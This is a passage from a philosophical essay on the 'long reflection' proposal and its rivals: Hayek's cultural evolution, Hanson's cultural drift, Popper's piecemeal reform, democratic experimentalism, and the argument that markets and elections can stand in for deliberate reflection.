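John Stuart Mill had a different worry, also raised in the Notre Dame essay, that people who follow a rule without knowing its purpose hold it as a "dead dogma" and cannot tell when it no longer serves that purpose. Henrich answers that understanding can do harm. Naskapi hunters in Labrador used to heat a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Caribou learn to avoid places where they have met hunters, so the best plan is to choose places at random, which people are bad at doing. Henrich suggests, only as a possibility, that the cracks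 supplied the randomness and that hunters who understood this would have begun to follow their hunches instead. If he is right, open discussion could destroy some useful customs, and proponents of a long reflection should count that as a disadvantage.

### Criticising one rule by appeal to others

Hayek did not think people had to accept every inherited rule. In the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* he describes "immanent criticism", which means judging a rule by whether it fits with the other rules a society accepts. People in a country that punishes kidnapping and enforces only contracts that both sides agreed to can object to slavery without a new theory of value. Hayek ruled out judging all of a society's rules at once from a standpoint outside them.

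Oakeshott illustrated a similar idea with women's suffrage. He thought the only good reason for giving women the vote was that the law already treated them as citizens in most other important respects, so excluding them from voting no longer made sense. This fits some of the history, but it has the awkward implication that women with fewer other rights would have had a weaker claim to the vote.

Like Kumar and Campbell's consistency reasoning, immanent criticism can expose a conflict between two rules without showing which should give way. New Jersey could have ended its unequal treatment of single women and wives by letting wives vote, but it excluded all women instead. In a society whose rules were consistently cruel, an immanent critic would have no conflict to expose. Real societies are rarely so consistent, and the British in the 1780s already had many rules that the slave trade violated.

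People can also look for conflicts among a society's rules deliberately, in courts and commissions. Hayek thought judges had long done this, and in the third volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* he proposed an assembly whose only task would be to revise the general rules of conduct. People would vote for its members once in their lives, at about 45, choosing from others of the same age, and the members would serve for fifteen years. Hayek distrusted grand designs, but this assembly would be a convened body, so the institutions he recommended fit the strong version of the substitute view less well than the version that treats convened bodies as a complement.

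### Hanson's argument from cultural drift

Hayek's account depends on selection between groups, which can fail. Selection works only if many separate groups try different rules, groups with bad rules decline, and both the rules and the circumstances they suit change slowly enough for selection to keep up. Robin Hanson, who also rejects the long reflection, argues in *Our Big Oops* (2025) that these conditions held three centuries ago but no longer do.

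He limits the claim to features that people can't easily vary on their own. In an interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he compares them to the rules of a firm. An employee can try out a new way of taking notes, but not a new way of firing people, so a firm's general rules improve mainly when firms with bad ones lose to firms with better ones. Technology and business methods are still evolving well, because anyone may try a new one. Norms about marriage, or laws against paying organ donors, bind whole countries or nearly the whole world. For these shared norms Hanson contrasts the two periods as follows:

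| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, about a thousand people in each | A few hundred national cultures, beneath one worldwide elite culture |
| Selection between them | War, famine and disease destroyed cultures that went wrong | Mostly differences in birth rates |
| Change in surroundings | Population doubled about every thousand years | The economy doubles in under twenty years |
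| Change from within | Slow, and mostly unnoticed | Activists and youth movements seek it out |

In a toy model, how common a harmful custom becomes depends on how often cultures adopt it and how often the cultures that have it collapse. Suppose that in each generation 1 per cent of healthy cultures adopt the custom, and 20 per cent of the cultures that have it collapse and are replaced by healthy neighbours. The share of cultures with the custom settles at about 5 per cent. If instead 5 per cent adopt it and only 1 per cent of those that have it collapse, the share settles at about 83 per cent. If there is only one culture, it has no healthy neighbour to replace it when it collapses.

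Hanson concludes that shared norms are drifting into maladaptation, meaning they no longer help the people who hold them survive and multiply. His main evidence is falling birth rates, and he thinks rising mental illness and overspending on education and medicine may be further signs. He expects population to peak and decline, innovation to stop, and today's culture to give way to small religious groups with large families, much as Christians took over the Roman Empire. The Amish number about 400,000 and have doubled roughly every twenty years. At that rate they would reach about 410 million in two centuries and today's world population in just under three. Hanson calls this a simple projection of current trends.

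Cultural drift in Hanson's sense is cultural change that fails to track survival, whereas value drift is change in values that fails to track reasons. People might have excellent reasons to adopt a norm that lowers their birth rate, and a cruel norm might help its holders multiply.

### Objections to Hanson

The claim that cultures have merged into one is less secure than the table suggests. In the world surveys, national values moved apart, most of all on the personal freedoms that concern Hanson. His interviewer made the related point that religious and conservative people still have more children. Hanson answered that even ten distinct cultures would be very few compared with hundreds of thousands, which is a fair reply about the number of cultures. He could add that elites may be converging while their publics diverge, but the surveys do not separate elites from the public.

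Selection between cultures can work through imitation as well as through cultures dying out. Some Swiss voters, for example, may have copied the cantons that first let women vote. Hanson says in the interview that liberal values probably spread because the most successful societies were liberal and others feared being left behind. If so, selection by imitation was strong during the centuries in which he thinks selection was failing. He says that people still copy successful elites, but that the marks of success have drifted too.

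*Know-How Copying Is Fundamental to Human Culture* (Moore and Tennie, 2025) reports that the philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks it is misleading to call cultural evolution Darwinian, because cultures have no clear lines of descent from parent to offspring. This objection weakens Hanson's comparison between cultures and species. His central worry is less affected, since it requires only that some norms are hard for small groups to vary and that nothing quickly punishes the bad ones.

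The forecast of collapse is the least certain part of the argument. The interviewer accepted most of the argument, but wrote in *Considerations on Cultural Drift* that he does not trust the economic models that link a falling population to an end to innovation. Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson cites, says that his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd, a leading theorist of cultural evolution, thinks that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation depend less on population size, and says he would be more worried if humanity were down to 100,000 people. Hanson accepts that cheap AI systems with human-level abilities would let innovation continue, but doubts they will arrive in time, which the interviewer finds too pessimistic.

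The most important objection to the substitute view concerns what counts as going wrong. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks why drift is a problem for humanity, since selection is supposed to replace less adaptive cultures with more adaptive ones. Hanson replied that people value things about their culture that would disappear with it, and that the fall of such a global culture would do widespread damage. These are good reasons to care, but they appeal to present values rather than adaptiveness. He thinks cultural evolution was working well in 1700, when few people questioned slavery. Someone who thinks abolition was progress can't use adaptiveness as the test of a good value. They might still accept it as a constraint, because values whose holders disappear will have little influence on the future.

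Hanson's argument is therefore much stronger evidence against Hayek's reason for trusting gradual change than against gradual change itself. If selection between cultures no longer works on shared norms, we can't assume that the norms now spreading have survived such selection. Defenders of the substitute view would then have to show that people correct moral errors in some other way, such as through moral learning.

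Restoring the old conditions would have serious drawbacks. Hanson considers splitting the world into many insular groups, which would slow innovation, and notes that poverty, war and disease would bring selection back. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* reviews milder remedies and describes obstacles to most of them. Governments could subsidise unusual communities, but the children would join the mainstream unless the communities were closed to outsiders, and most people dislike cults. Regions could set their own norms on marriage and schooling, but national law now governs much of that. Someone would have to decide how much variety in values to allow and at what scale, and persuade people to tolerate customs they think wrong.

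## Step-by-step reform and democratic experiment

Hayek trusted small, unplanned departures from custom. His friend Karl Popper also wanted small changes, but wanted people to make them on purpose, watch the results and correct their mistakes. Later writers turned this idea into methods for a society to learn what to value by trying things out. These methods are the most practical alternative to a long reflection, but they also involve a great deal of reflection.

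### Popper against the blueprint

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked grand political designs in *The Poverty of Historicism* and *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. A lecture he gave in 1940, reproduced in full in *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022), contains a short version of the argument. It begins with the reasoning of a "utopian engineer", who holds that rational action needs an aim and that partial aims can lead people astray. The engineer concludes that people should work out what the ideal society is and draw up a blueprint for it before taking any political action.

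Popper thought this reasoning was dangerous because it was attractive. Building an ideal society takes longer than a lifetime, and people's ideals change in the meantime, so the steps already taken may lead away from what the builders' successors want. Rebuilding everything also hurts many people, and a government determined to finish has to ignore or silence their complaints, so it cannot find out whether the plan is working. Finally, nobody has the experience needed to rebuild a whole society. An engineer can design a whole factory only because she and others have already made many mistakes with smaller parts of one.

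His alternative, piecemeal social engineering, is to look for the greatest and most urgent evils and reform one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the schools. People who cannot agree on an ideal society can often agree that somebody is suffering. If a reform fails, the damage is limited and people can adjust the reform. A reform is small if it changes few institutions, even if it affects many people, so a new national tax can be a piecemeal experiment.

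The long reflection resembles the first step of Popper's utopian engineer, who settles the ideal before acting. Popper warned that people who do this may keep putting off action until conditions improve. But Ord and MacAskill want to postpone only irreversible steps, not the relief of poverty or disease. Popper's point that ideals change supports postponing those steps, since later generations may want something different. His argument is a stronger objection to Ord's hope of a final answer, because he doubted that any rational method could settle the ultimate aim once and for all.

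It can be hard to tell which reforms are piecemeal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote his two books. Those experiments came to include the collectivisation of agriculture, which led to some ten million deaths, though the full horrors were not yet widely known when he wrote. If Popper could misjudge this, a reformer's claim to be taking small steps is weak evidence. Better signs are whether people can complain safely and whether the government can change course.

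### Muddling through

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials already work by small steps, and mostly have to. In *The science of "muddling" through*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an administrator who must set policy on inflation. One method, which nobody could carry out, is to rank every relevant value, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, then list every possible policy, including the abolition of all prices, and calculate which policy achieves the most. The other, "successive limited comparisons", is to compare a few policies that differ only slightly from the present one.

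In the second method, people choose their values and their policies together. Suppose one policy would bring 3 per cent inflation and 5 per cent unemployment, and another 4 per cent inflation and 4.5 per cent unemployment. An official who picks the second has decided that, as things stand, cutting unemployment by half a point is worth an extra point of inflation. She never has to say how much jobs matter in general compared with savings, and she might choose differently if inflation were already 10 per cent. If Lindblom is right, participants in a long reflection who try to rank values in the abstract will lack information that people get only by facing particular choices.

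However, comparing policies that differ only slightly can leave out the most important question. In 1788 Parliament limited how many captives a slave ship could carry for its size. An official who compared that limit with a slightly stricter one would not have asked whether ships should carry captives at all.

Lindblom's answer was that other people would raise such questions. *Assessing incrementalism* explains that he believed every important value or interest has a watchdog, so bargaining among many groups takes account of more values than any single analyst could. People enslaved in the British trade did eventually get a watchdog when the Quakers and their allies began to campaign, but the trade was by then well over a century old. According to *Lindblom's lament*, he later had misgivings. In *Inquiry and Change* (1990) he worried that inequality, conformity and "political docility" make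 people worse at examining their problems, and people who have learned not to question an arrangement make poor watchdogs.

Kevin Kelly's version is more optimistic. He coined the word "protopia" in 2011, in a blog post that, according to *Protopia* (Eklof, 2024), answered critics who called him a utopian. Kelly defines it in *Slouching towards Protopia* as a state that is slightly better today than yesterday and contains as many new problems as new benefits. Kelly (2014) argues in *The Technium* that progress is still possible because each new technology gives people a choice they did not have before, which he thinks tips the balance slightly towards the good. A gain of 1 per cent a year, compounded, doubles the total in about 70 years.

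A loss of 1 per cent a year, though, would halve what people have in about 70 years, and Kelly does not make anyone responsible for finding out whether things are getting better or worse. Extra choices are also not always a benefit, since people would be better off without the option of using a weapon that could kill everyone. Kelly argues that people steer technologies by using them, and that prohibitions only postpone them. Supporters of the long reflection could accept his point about prohibitions, because they are asking for postponement.

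### Experiments in living

The idea that people can learn what is valuable by experiment is older than Popper. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that because people are fallible, they need different experiments in living as well as different opinions. He thought individuals should be free to try out ways of life that do not injure others, and that everyone could then see how those lives turn out. *Experiments of Living Constitutionalism* (Sunstein, 2023) describes a way of reading the American constitution that would protect such experiments by groups as well as individuals, in matters such as family life, schooling and work.

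Mill's experiments work best when the person who chooses a life also bears the results, which a slaveholder did not.

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that experience should change people's aims as well as their methods. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he recalled Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners like the taste of the roasted meat, and from then on people burn down a house whenever they want pork. They treat the pork as worth having no matter what they lose to get it. Someone who learns what they must give up for an aim, and what else pursuing it brings about, may have good reason to change the aim.

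According to *Democratic Experimentalism* (Sabel and Simon, 2017), Dewey wanted people to treat political proposals as "working hypotheses", acting on them, watching the consequences closely and revising them. He took science as his model because anyone may challenge an accepted belief and scientists settle the dispute by agreeing on a test. But he did not want to leave the judging to experts, because he thought only the people who live under a policy know where it causes them trouble.

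Philip Kitcher, a philosopher who builds on Dewey, wants moral progress to depend less on luck. In *Moral Progress* (2021) he considers the abolition of slavery, the widening of opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love. In each case people who suffered under the old rules had objected long before those in power listened. He thinks societies should seek out such complaints and discuss them with everyone affected, using the best available information and looking for an outcome all of them can live with. Like Popper, he measures progress by the problems people have solved, so nobody needs to know what a perfect society would be like. But he would put much more organised effort into discussion than the word "gradual" suggests.

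### A procedure for local trials

The legal scholars Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel described institutions that such a society might have in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (1998). Local "governance councils" of public officials would set goals after looking at what other places have done, choose who will provide the services and, after a fixed period, review both the results and the goals. Citizens would take part because they know things officials don't. For example, a bus company can run its buses on time without noticing that they miss the hours when people travel to work. Dorf and Sabel said that nobody had yet fully established such a council, though parts of the idea were already in use.

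Sabel and Simon describe a more general version, in which the centre may be a national government and the local units its regions, or the centre a school district and the units its schools. The procedure has four steps:

1. The centre, the local units and other people with a stake agree on a goal in general terms, such as an adequate education, and on provisional ways to measure progress.
2. Each local unit pursues the goal in whatever way it thinks best.
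3. Each unit reports its results, and the centre compares them with those of units that used other methods. A unit that is making no progress has to explain why and say what it will change.
4. Everyone uses the comparison to revise the goal, the measures and the procedure, and the cycle begins again.

The education of disabled children in the United States roughly follows these steps, though nobody designed it that way. In 1972, after parents sued, federal courts ordered schools in Pennsylvania and Washington, D.C., to stop excluding disabled children. In 1975 Congress set the general goal by requiring states that accepted federal money to offer every disabled child a "free appropriate public education". Congress left the content to local schools, where staff and parents write a plan for each child and review it at least once a year. It later required states to include disabled children in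 their standard tests, which made it easier to compare results.

Experience then changed the aim. Sabel and Simon report that schools found it hard to separate pupils with learning disabilities from others who had fallen behind, both in principle and in practice. In 2004 Congress allowed school districts to spend some of the money on struggling pupils who had no diagnosis. Some lower courts had accepted plans that promised barely more than trivial progress, but in 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that a child's plan must aim at progress appropriate to that child's circumstances.

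In about forty-five years, Americans went from disputing whether schools owed some children any education to disputing how much progress schools owed them. Judges, legislators and teachers gave reasons at each stage, so this was not drift. But the process began with parents fighting for their children, as one would expect from Anderson's account of abolition, and Congress took 29 years to act on the difficulty of separating the two groups. The sequence also does not show that the procedure helped children more than some other policy would have. Sabel and Simon warn that such systems produce only meetings and paperwork if people adopt the procedures without wanting to change anything, and that staff learn to satisfy the measurements if managers use them to punish.

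### Two camps

Hayek and the experimentalists both allow people to break rules. Hayek left it to neighbours to disapprove of the breach or copy it. Sabel and Simon describe organisations that tell their staff to depart from a rule when following it would defeat its purpose. The staff must report the departure, and colleagues review it. If they approve, they rewrite the rule to reflect what they have learned. The review requires colleagues to consider why the new practice is better, whereas Hayek's neighbours can copy it without doing so.

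The substitute view therefore contains two camps. One camp, which includes Kelly and, for the most part, Hayek, trusts change that nobody directs. It has to show that such change corrects moral errors often enough without anyone trying to correct them. The other camp, which includes Popper, Dewey, Kitcher, Dorf and Sabel, wants people to examine each step and keep examining. Lindblom falls between them, since his officials and watchdogs each think about their own part of a problem and nobody has to think about the whole.

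Experimentalists cannot hold the strong version of the substitute view, because a governance council, with its members, task and procedure, is a small convened reflection. They object to a single great reflection that comes before action, and want many small ones that accompany action and never end. This is fairly close to Ord's idea of a public conversation that goes on while ordinary life continues. The remaining disagreement is about whether people can discover values through abstract argument without trials, and whether some steps should wait until the argument is further along.

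### What learning by trial needs

Learning by trial depends on four conditions. Results must come back soon enough to guide the next step. There must be a comparison group, or people cannot distinguish a reform's effects from what would have happened anyway. People must be able to undo a step that goes wrong, and they must roughly agree in advance on what would count as going wrong.

| Condition | Women's suffrage in the Swiss cantons | Bans on cages for farm animals | Settling another star system |
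|---|---|---|---|
| Quick feedback | Within an election or two | Quick on prices, slower on welfare | Even a message takes at least four years |
| Someone to compare with | Other cantons | Countries without a ban | Nobody |
| Steps that can be undone | In law, though women would have a say | Yes | Perhaps not, once settlers are out of reach |
| Agreement on failure | Partial | Poor, since people disagree on how much animals matter | Very poor |

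Slow feedback limits how much anyone can learn. If each round of reform removes a fifth of the remaining harm and results take twenty years to appear, a century allows five rounds and leaves about a third of the original harm. If results take one year, a century allows a hundred rounds and leaves almost none.

Agreement on what counts as failure is the hardest condition to meet when values themselves are being tested. Someone who thinks women belong at home may count women voting as a failure even if nothing else changes. Popper would reply that people with different ideals still recognise many of the same evils, so they can test a disputed value by whether anyone suffers from it. This works for suffrage, but less well for the treatment of farm animals, because people also disagree about whose suffering counts.

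It also matters that people agree beforehand on how to judge each step. In *The Increment* (2015), the historian Timothy Burke criticizes projects whose supporters say that a step can be judged only after it has been taken, then justify each new step separately. Even an agreed measure can mislead. In *We can work it out*, Alexander (2024) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev asked in 1957 why chandeliers were becoming heavy enough to pull out of the ceiling. The planners had been judging success by how much raw material went into them.

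Comparison does not guarantee good lessons either. Livermore, a legal scholar, questions the old picture of American states as laboratories where impartial researchers look for good policy. He wants to discourage experiments that are likely to do harm. A party that wants to keep its opponents from voting can learn from other states which methods work.

Another weakness of small steps is that people can overlook how much they add up to. In *Small change good, big change bad*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes how some people see nothing worth reversing in a small change, while others imagine the trend continuing until the total change is very large. If a country cuts down 2 per cent of its remaining forest each year, no single year's loss looks alarming, but about half the forest is gone after 34 years. Experimentalists can guard against this by comparing each result with the starting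 point as well as the previous step.

### Thresholds and wider views

Robert Goodin, a political theorist, and Ilmar Waldner argued in *Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All* (1979) that small trials mislead when effects have thresholds. A lake may stay clear through thirty years of slowly rising pollution and then fill with algae within a season, so the results from those thirty years are falsely reassuring. Thresholds can also hide benefits. An hour of lessons a week may be too little to teach anyone a language, and a reformer who tries it could conclude that lessons don't work. Reformers need some theory of how the system behaves to interpret a small trial.

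An incrementalist can reply that theories also come from experience. People learned that lakes have thresholds because some lakes crossed them, and if different towns allow different amounts of pollution, one lake's collapse can warn the other towns. A large step would cross an unknown threshold with even less warning. This reply is good when there are many lakes, but when only one of something exists, such as the Earth's climate, there is no other case to learn from.

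Alexander makes the related objection that Popper offered a choice between reforming one institution at a time and rebuilding everything, and so left out changing several connected institutions together. Suppose a city wants less traffic. If it closes roads without adding buses, the remaining roads jam, and if it adds buses without closing roads, they sit in the same traffic as before. A reformer who tries each change alone will drop both, although together they might have worked. Alexander compares piecemeal reform to a climber who only walks uphill and so gets stuck on the nearest hill, with a mountain in view. He cites Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the postwar reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain as examples of a better approach.

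Alexander is right that Popper's rule is too strict, but experimentalists can give it up. Dorf and Sabel already say that job training depends on childcare and other services, and that officials must adjust them together. The New Deal is also an awkward example for him to use against them, because Roosevelt campaigned on "bold, persistent experimentation" and his government replaced several programmes that failed. Still, people who change five things at once learn less about which one worked and risk more if they are wrong.

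In *Mixed-Scanning* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni suggested combining broad and detailed views. He imagined a weather satellite with two cameras, one covering the whole sky in little detail and the other examining whatever looked unusual. Examining the whole sky in detail would cost too much, but a forecaster who looked only where storms had formed recently would miss a storm somewhere new. He thought governments should likewise take a broad view when making a few fundamental decisions and work by small steps in between, because small steps alone would leave them without a direction.

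In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom replied to critics of this kind that a fast series of small changes can transform a society sooner than an occasional large change, which opponents usually block. He also welcomed broad, even utopian speculation, as long as nobody mistook it for a complete analysis. That concession makes his position easier to defend but narrows the difference between him and Etzioni. His method also makes nobody responsible for this speculation or for checking whether a series of sensible small choices is leading somewhere bad.

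### Many problems at once

In *Viatopia*, published by Forethought in January 2026, MacAskill treats Popper and Kelly as sharing the view that people should solve the most urgent problems one by one, without acting on a larger picture of where society should go. He sees much in its favour, but doubts it can guide priorities when superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain, arrives and many huge problems come at once. People would have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down and invest in wisdom, security and the ability to cooperate. He thinks the one-by-one method either gives people no way to choose or favours quick gains at the expense of the long term.

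Popper allowed more than the objection suggests. In the 1940 lecture he said that a piecemeal reformer "may or may not have a blueprint of society before his mind", so she can keep a larger picture as long as she doesn't impose it. His rule for ranking problems was to relieve the worst misery first. But the rule does not settle MacAskill's example, since disease causes misery and so might an AI disaster, and choosing between them depends on how likely each is. The rule also ignores what MacAskill cares about most, because it would give Popper's reformer nothing urgent to do in a future without suffering, even if that future fell far short of what people could have achieved.

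Lindblom would answer that nobody has to rank the problems in general. People could ask whether three more months of testing a particular system are worth a three-month delay to the medicines it might help find, and ask again when they know more. Dorf and Sabel could add that countries can try different rules and compare the results. This is sensible for AI in schools or hospitals, but it helps much less when one country's mistake could endanger everyone.

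All these answers depend on results arriving before the next decision is due. Special education took decades to revise its aims, and even a council that reviewed its goals every year would fall behind if the problems changed every month. Experimentalists could try to learn faster, perhaps by running many trials at once, but some effects would still take time to appear. Otherwise, they would have to slow down whatever they are trying to govern until the method can keep up. This would call for the kind of restraint that Ord and MacAskill want from a long reflection, but the aim would be to keep learning from trials rather than to find out first what is ultimately valuable.

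## Markets and elections instead of a convened reflection

If experimentalists have to slow down the changes they are trying to govern, they need some of the restraint that Ord and MacAskill want. The fifth premise of the substitute view is that convening a reflection isn't worth the trouble, either because existing institutions would do as well or because the power needed to hold one would be dangerous. Goldstein and Salib rely mainly on the first reason, and Hanson on the second.

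### Institutions before outcomes

Goldstein and Salib think longtermists have spent too much time asking which outcomes would be best in the far future, including which values should prevail and who should own what, and too little asking which institutions are most likely to lead to good outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. Their own answer is liberalism, by which they mean market economies under democratic government. In a conversation with Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, they called this a "null hypothesis", on which today's liberal institutions may already provide most of the answers.

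They take the standard arguments for markets and democracy and ask whether each would still hold given very capable AI, space settlement and explosive growth. They conclude that most would, and some would become stronger. The argument that voting pools information, for example, would become weaker. If each of 101 people is right 60 per cent of the time, and they judge independently, a majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If better technology makes each person right 99 per cent of the time, voting can add little accuracy.

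### The analogy with Marx

Goldstein and Salib's main historical example is Karl Marx. Like longtermists today, he lived near the start of a great economic change, and he identified real pressures, including those toward lower wages and the concentration of capital and power. From these he predicted a crisis, and he called for a new kind of society. Goldstein and Salib point out that wages are now far higher than in his day, inequality is lower and more people share political power. In their view, Marx went wrong because he could not foresee how people would adjust. Voters in the industrial countries built welfare states, and the successors of coal miners became ultrasound technicians, a job nobody in the nineteenth century could have imagined.

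One successful adjustment is weak evidence that liberal societies adjust in general. Goldstein and Salib add electrification, the atomic age and the digital revolution as examples, but the nuclear one is doubtful. Avoiding nuclear war depended partly on luck and partly on the restraint of the Soviet Union, which was neither a democracy nor a market economy. If there had been a nuclear war, there might have been nobody left to count the atomic age as a failure.

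Societies also adjusted slowly to industrialization, and not only through liberal institutions. Marx published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867, but Britain didn't found its National Health Service until 1948. Germany introduced sickness insurance in 1883 under Chancellor Otto von Bismarck, who answered to the emperor instead of parliament and wanted to draw workers away from socialism.

Bismarck's motive fits a theory from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that Goldstein and Salib use. When the poor might revolt, the rich would rather pay taxes than risk losing everything. But the poor have no reason to trust a promise of future taxes, because the rich can break it once the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable, because a vote is hard to take back. On this theory, industrial societies adjusted because workers could threaten them. Goldstein and Salib are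 unsure whether that threat will grow or shrink, since new technology might help governments detect revolts or give citizens more powerful weapons. If the threat shrinks, the adjustment to industry is a poor guide to later ones.

### What people learn by buying and selling

Goldstein and Salib's first argument for markets is Hayek's argument from scattered knowledge. They think it would still apply if a planner used AI to collect this knowledge, because AI may be good at combining information but still has to get it from people. Much of that information is tacit, and people reveal it only when they choose between real offers at real prices. On a stronger version, which they take from a later essay by Hayek, the information does not exist until someone faces the choice. For example, a woman who has never been offered Fridays off for a fifth less pay may not know what a free Friday is worth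 to her until she takes or refuses the offer.

People therefore learn about their own values in markets, but only how much they want one thing compared with another, not whether they are right to want it. The theorems behind Goldstein and Salib's second argument do not address this either. They show that, under certain conditions, competitive markets reach a Pareto efficient result, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. A society in which one person owns all the bread and wants to keep it can be Pareto efficient, so Goldstein and Salib rely on taxes and transfers to correct the distribution.

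They expect AI to remove many of the obstacles to efficient markets by making it cheaper to strike and enforce bargains. Markets have less to offer people who are not yet born, since prices reflect the preferences of people who are alive to pay them. They suggest that people who live for thousands of years will have selfish reasons to care about the distant future. But they admit that such people would prefer investments whose gains they could keep, and would help the unborn mainly by paying for things everyone can use, such as scientific discoveries.

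They also concede that the theorems measure welfare by whether people get what they prefer. On other theories, such as hedonism, which holds that only pleasure matters, a market could work perfectly and produce little of value. They acknowledge that locked-in values would then be more worrying. But they doubt that their case depends on moral progress, because markets can serve selfish people well.

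These concessions remove much of the support for the fifth premise, because a long reflection is partly meant to find out whether satisfying preferences is what matters. If so, Goldstein and Salib have a strong case that nobody needs to convene one. Otherwise, a civilisation could trade efficiently for millions of years and miss most of what it might have achieved, like the desire-satisfying civilisation in *For A Deep Reflection*.

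### What voters can correct

Democracy more plausibly corrects moral errors than markets do. Voters can remove bad rulers without bloodshed and reverse bad policies, and the losers accept the result because they may win next time. Voters only need to tell when things are going badly, not recognise the best policy in advance. Goldstein and Salib think this ability to correct errors will matter more in the far future, when the range of possible mistakes will be wider and a dictator might live for centuries.

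Voters notice a recession quickly, but the few Britons who could vote in 1780 would have seen no sign that the slave trade was hurting them. Goldstein and Salib rely on argument between people with different values to correct moral errors like this. MacAskill worries that people will avoid such argument if they suspect that accepting the truth would require them to change. Goldstein and Salib reply with a story about two moralists. One protects his beliefs by retreating to the desert, where he may die without followers. The other preaches to anyone who will listen and risks being persuaded by them. Over time, most surviving beliefs will be those of people who were willing to argue.

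This account works only if isolation puts groups at a disadvantage and, as its proponents say, if open exchange favours true beliefs over catchy ones. Isolation may not be a disadvantage, since cheap machines could keep a sect comfortable in the desert indefinitely. As for the second condition, preaching has also spread prejudice and superstition effectively.

### The charge of faint-heartedness

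Goldstein and Salib call both viatopia and the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal", meaning that the proposals sound liberal in general terms but could become illiberal in practice.

MacAskill formally defines viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Suppose a small group of well-meaning people could seize power, with a 20 per cent chance of creating a society worth 50 per cent of the maximum, while keeping markets and democracy would certainly produce a society worth 45 per cent. If a failed coup is worth nothing, the coup has an expected value of 0.2 × 50 = 10 per cent, yet it is the only plan that could produce a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib are not sure which plan MacAskill's view would recommend.

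MacAskill could easily reply that viatopia describes a good position and is not a rule for choosing between gambles. The example also assumes how much ordinary institutions would achieve, which is disputed. Goldstein and Salib prefer whichever institutions would produce the most value on average, so if markets and democracy were worth only 5 per cent, they would have to prefer the coup.

Their objection to the long reflection is a dilemma. If the economy grows by 3 per cent a year, it will be more than 360 times larger in 200 years. To spend those two centuries preparing for such a change, people would first have to prevent it, which would be illiberal. Alternatively, the long reflection might be the arguing and revising that liberal societies have done for centuries, but then it is unclear what its proponents want to add.

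Ord's version avoids the dilemma, because growth and argument would both continue while people postponed a few irreversible steps. Whether postponing settlement of the stars would hold back growth depends on how long the delay lasted. The Sun gives out about twenty trillion times as much energy as people now use. If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would reach the Sun's whole output in roughly a thousand years. So a two-century ban on leaving the solar system need not limit growth, but a ban lasting MacAskill's 10,000 years would.

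Goldstein and Salib would oppose even a short ban, because they want governments to hand out property rights in space and let owners trade. They are not worried that the first owners would control everything, since the once-dominant Standard Oil and U.S. Steel do not dominate world markets today. But the American government broke up Standard Oil, as they mention, and governments may be unable to do the same to a company several light years away. Other liberals are more willing to accept restraint. Schmidt argues in *The Freedom of Future People* that securing the freedom of later generations plausibly justifies some limits on people alive today, for example to reduce climate change.

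Goldstein and Salib compare liberal institutions with a coup and with a halt to growth. They don't consider a liberal society that convenes a reflection by ordinary means, as Ireland did when its elected government set up the Constitutional Convention and put a proposal to the voters. They make a good argument against replacing markets and elections with a reflection, but give little reason to think that a reflection within those institutions would not help.

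### Whether deliberation has moved values

Hanson gives a more direct reason to expect little from a long reflection. Specialists in morality seem to have changed values very little so far. In the Overcoming Bias post *Moral Progress Is Not Like STEM Progress*, he contrasts statistics with arranging a home. Anyone can trace a statistical test back through teachers to the person who devised it, and the details of the test affect the result. People can also give reasons for what they keep in which drawer, and they prefer their homes to those of past centuries. But the homes are better mainly because people are richer, not because of experts on arranging drawers.

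He thinks moral progress is more like arranging a home. Each generation cites new authors, but their arguments closely resemble much older ones, so he suspects people use the arguments to justify changes they would have made anyway. He attributes most apparent progress either to wealth and safety, which make it easier to behave well, or to drift, which looks like progress because people judge the past by present standards.

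Anderson (2015) partly supports him, finding that traditional philosophical arguments, including the Golden Rule, largely failed to overcome the biases that sustained American slavery. But she recommends bias correction and experiments in living instead, and people can deliberately organise both.

One result of Hanson's tracing test also counts against him. The diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* can be traced to parliamentary hearings as easily as a statistical test can be traced to its origin. The hearings supplied facts rather than a new moral principle, so a convened body can be useful even if philosophers have nothing new to teach it.

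If Hanson is right, his argument weakens the case for gradual value change at least as much as the case for a long reflection, because neither wealth nor drift reliably corrects moral errors. Hanson accepts something like this in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, where he says that people are rightly cautious about changing things that much else depends on, yet change their most fundamental values "somewhat with abandon".

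### The power needed to stop change

Hanson's original objection, from 2021, is that irreversible change is common. Suppose most families in a region buy cars over thirty years. Shops and employers move to places drivers can reach, the railway closes, and new houses spread across the countryside. Nobody chose this outcome as a whole. People could rebuild the old towns, but only at enormous cost. Hanson argues that many small choices are correlated in this way, and that within a few decades they often add up to changes too broad and deep to undo at a reasonable price.

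Preventing every such change for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson thinks that only a world government could do it, and that this control might never end. People would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

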